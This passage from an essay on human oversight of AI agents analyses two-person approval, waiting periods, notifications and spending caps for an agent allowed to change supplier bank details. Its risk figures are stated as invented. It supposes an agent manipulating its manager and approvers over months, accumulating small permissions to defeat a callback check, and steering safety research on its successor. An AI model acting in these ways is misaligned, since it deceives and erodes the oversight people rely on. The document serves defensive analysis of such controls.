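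Finally, the company limits what a wrong decision could cost. The agent may change two accounts a day, and each changed account may receive no more than €5,000 in total until someone has telephoned the supplier. The permission lasts 20 working days. The company could therefore lose at most 2 × 20 × €5,000 = €200,000 through false account numbers. It should decide whether it could bear that loss before anyone reads the four pages.

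### A forged manager and a persuaded one

The design works well against a forged message because the operators don't have to recognise the forgery. Even a genuine message from the head of accounts would change nothing. A criminal who stole her login could submit the form, but she would hear about it when the engineer or the auditor asked her a question, or when the clerk mentioned the notice. Notifying her directly as well would be better. The criminal's best remaining option is to get a false name onto the list of approvers.

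Suppose instead that the head of accounts did send the message, after the agent spent several weeks persuading her. She will confirm the request to anyone who calls, so the outcome depends on the approvers' evidence. If the agent exaggerated the number of late payments, the auditor should find out from the bank's records. If it left out the risk of doctored invoices, the engineer's test should reveal the risk.

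The decision is difficult when everything the agent told the head of accounts is true. The company does pay suppliers late, and the agent does make fewer mistakes than the staff. The approvers may then grant the permission, and they may be right to. They can't tell from the evidence whether the agent wants it to do its job or for some other purpose, so the €200,000 limit and the expiry date have to guard against the second possibility. The head of accounts may also repeat the agent's arguments to the auditor over lunch. A rule against lobbying approvers would help a little, but no payment system or database can enforce it.

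### When the agent has influenced both approvers

The hardest case for these controls is an agent that has worked with both approvers for a year. It drafts the auditor's reports and helps the engineer write tests. It has described changes to bank details as routine and low-risk in dozens of documents, without ever mentioning the permission. Both approvers grant the permission after looking at proper evidence, but they look for less of it than they would have a year earlier.

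That leaves the people who receive the notices. Earlier examples gave an 11% chance that a false request fools two approvers who share half their risk, and a 14% chance that a fraud survives a wait twice as long as outsiders usually take to notice it. If the two stages fail independently, a bad request gets through with probability

0.11 × 0.14 ≈ 0.015, or about 1.5%.

Multiplying is valid only if whatever misled the approvers has no effect on the people notified. Let *c* be the share of wrongly approved requests for which the same influence also keeps everyone notified from objecting. The probability becomes

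0.11 × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.14).

The table also shows the result for the more persuasive AI system considered earlier, which fooled each approver 45% of the time and both of them 28% of the time.

| Share of wrong approvals where the influence also reaches those notified (*c*) | Each approver fooled 20% of the time | Each approver fooled 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 4% |
| A quarter | 4% | 10% |
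| Half | 6% | 16% |
| All | 11% | 28% |

If half of the influence carries over, a bad request is about four times as likely to get through as simple multiplication would give. If all of it carries over, the wait adds no protection. All the inputs are invented, so the table can help compare designs but can't predict how often one will fail.

Influence can easily carry over by accident. The finance director might ask the agent to summarise the morning's messages, including the notice about its own permission. The outside accountant is less exposed, but may not understand why the change matters. A company may have to spend an hour explaining the supplier file to someone who never uses the agent. That seems worthwhile because reducing *c* from a half to zero lowers the failure rate from 6% to 1.5%.

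### Decisions these controls do not fit

Dual control, delays and role separation work by holding back a specific action, so they can't stop a gradual change in people's judgement. In the example of the engineer and the auditor, the harm happened over a year of ordinary work, and by the time a request arrived, both honestly agreed with it. A company could check for such drift by giving its approvers some old requests each year, without the original decisions, to see whether they now approve what they once refused. A different answer might mean that they have learned something, so someone who doesn't work with the agent should look at the reasons.

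Many small approvals can also add up to a large one. The agent might ask for permission to correct suppliers' postal addresses, then their contact names, then their telephone numbers. None of these changes moves money, but the clerk rings the number on file to confirm new bank details, so an agent that can edit that number can undermine the callback. Each time the agent asks for another permission, the company should review the whole set and ask whether it would grant them all together today.

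Repeated requests have a similar effect. If each bad request has a 1.5% chance of success and the agent can get someone to submit a new one every week, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.985⁵², or about 54%. This assumes that earlier refusals don't bind later approvers or make them warier.

Research conclusions are even harder to protect with these controls. Suppose an AI company uses a model to help test whether its successor is safe. The model suggests the experiments, writes the code and summarises the results. The company can require two people to approve the successor's release and can delay it for 24 hours, but neither control stops a team from believing that the successor is harmless. Researchers will already have chosen their next experiments based on that belief, and the two approvers will probably read the same summary.

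Anthropic's 2025 standard for deploying models requires the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that a system is operating within the accepted risk. Researchers could do the same before an experiment, so that the model can't argue for an easier test once the results are in. The model could still have influenced the choice of test. A separate team could repeat a few of the experiments without the model's help, though fewer people may be able to do this as models take on more of the research.

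Some AI systems make too many decisions for people to check them all. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 answers in student tests, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as focusing on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. The researchers recorded participants' experiences but did not measure how many wrong marks they caught.

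An AI agent can take more actions than people can practically review. If it takes 5,000 actions a day and two people each spend 30 seconds on every one, they need 83 hours a day between them, which is the work of more than ten full-time staff. Other actions are too urgent to wait for review, such as blocking an attack on a network. People can only set limits for such actions in advance and have the point of action enforce them. Changes to these limits can then require two approvers and a waiting period, because they should be much less frequent than the actions themselves.

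### Do the controls create false assurance?

The best reason to use these controls is that they don't require anyone to detect deception. They also protect against mistakes by an honest agent, or by an honest manager who hasn't thought about doctored invoices. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, two-party control leaves less activity to monitor for signs of an attack. When something goes wrong, the company has a record of what each person approved, which it wouldn't have if they had agreed in a corridor conversation.

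Requiring two signatures may make a decision look safer than it is. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions that an effective overseer must meet: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct and the motivation to do the job properly. A two-person rule gives an approver the power to refuse but not the knowledge or the motivation, and a log of approvals doesn't show whether the approver had either. Someone who signs 30 requests a day may serve mainly as a person for the company to blame if a decision goes wrong.

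A company may respond to false assurance by taking larger risks, as the payment office did when it raised its limit after hiring a second approver. Suppose a single approver would let through 20% of bad requests and the full procedure lets through 1.5%. The company is better off only if any new permissions it grants in response allow less than about 13 times as much harm as before (20 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 13). If the agent's influence has spread and the procedure really lets through 6%, that limit falls to about three times.

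It would be hard to find out which figure is right. A company would have to plant about 200 false requests, and have none get through, to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1.5%. An office that handles 20 permission requests a year can't hide 200 fakes among them. It could use far fewer to test the approvers and the people notified separately, but those tests would not show how often the same influence reaches both groups. A planted request also would not reproduce the effect of working with the agent for a year.

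The procedure can give false assurance, which is a good reason not to treat it as proof of safety. But removing the second approver and the wait would leave the agent with fewer people to persuade, so the company has reason to keep both. It can still set the agent's spending limits as if only one person had approved them.
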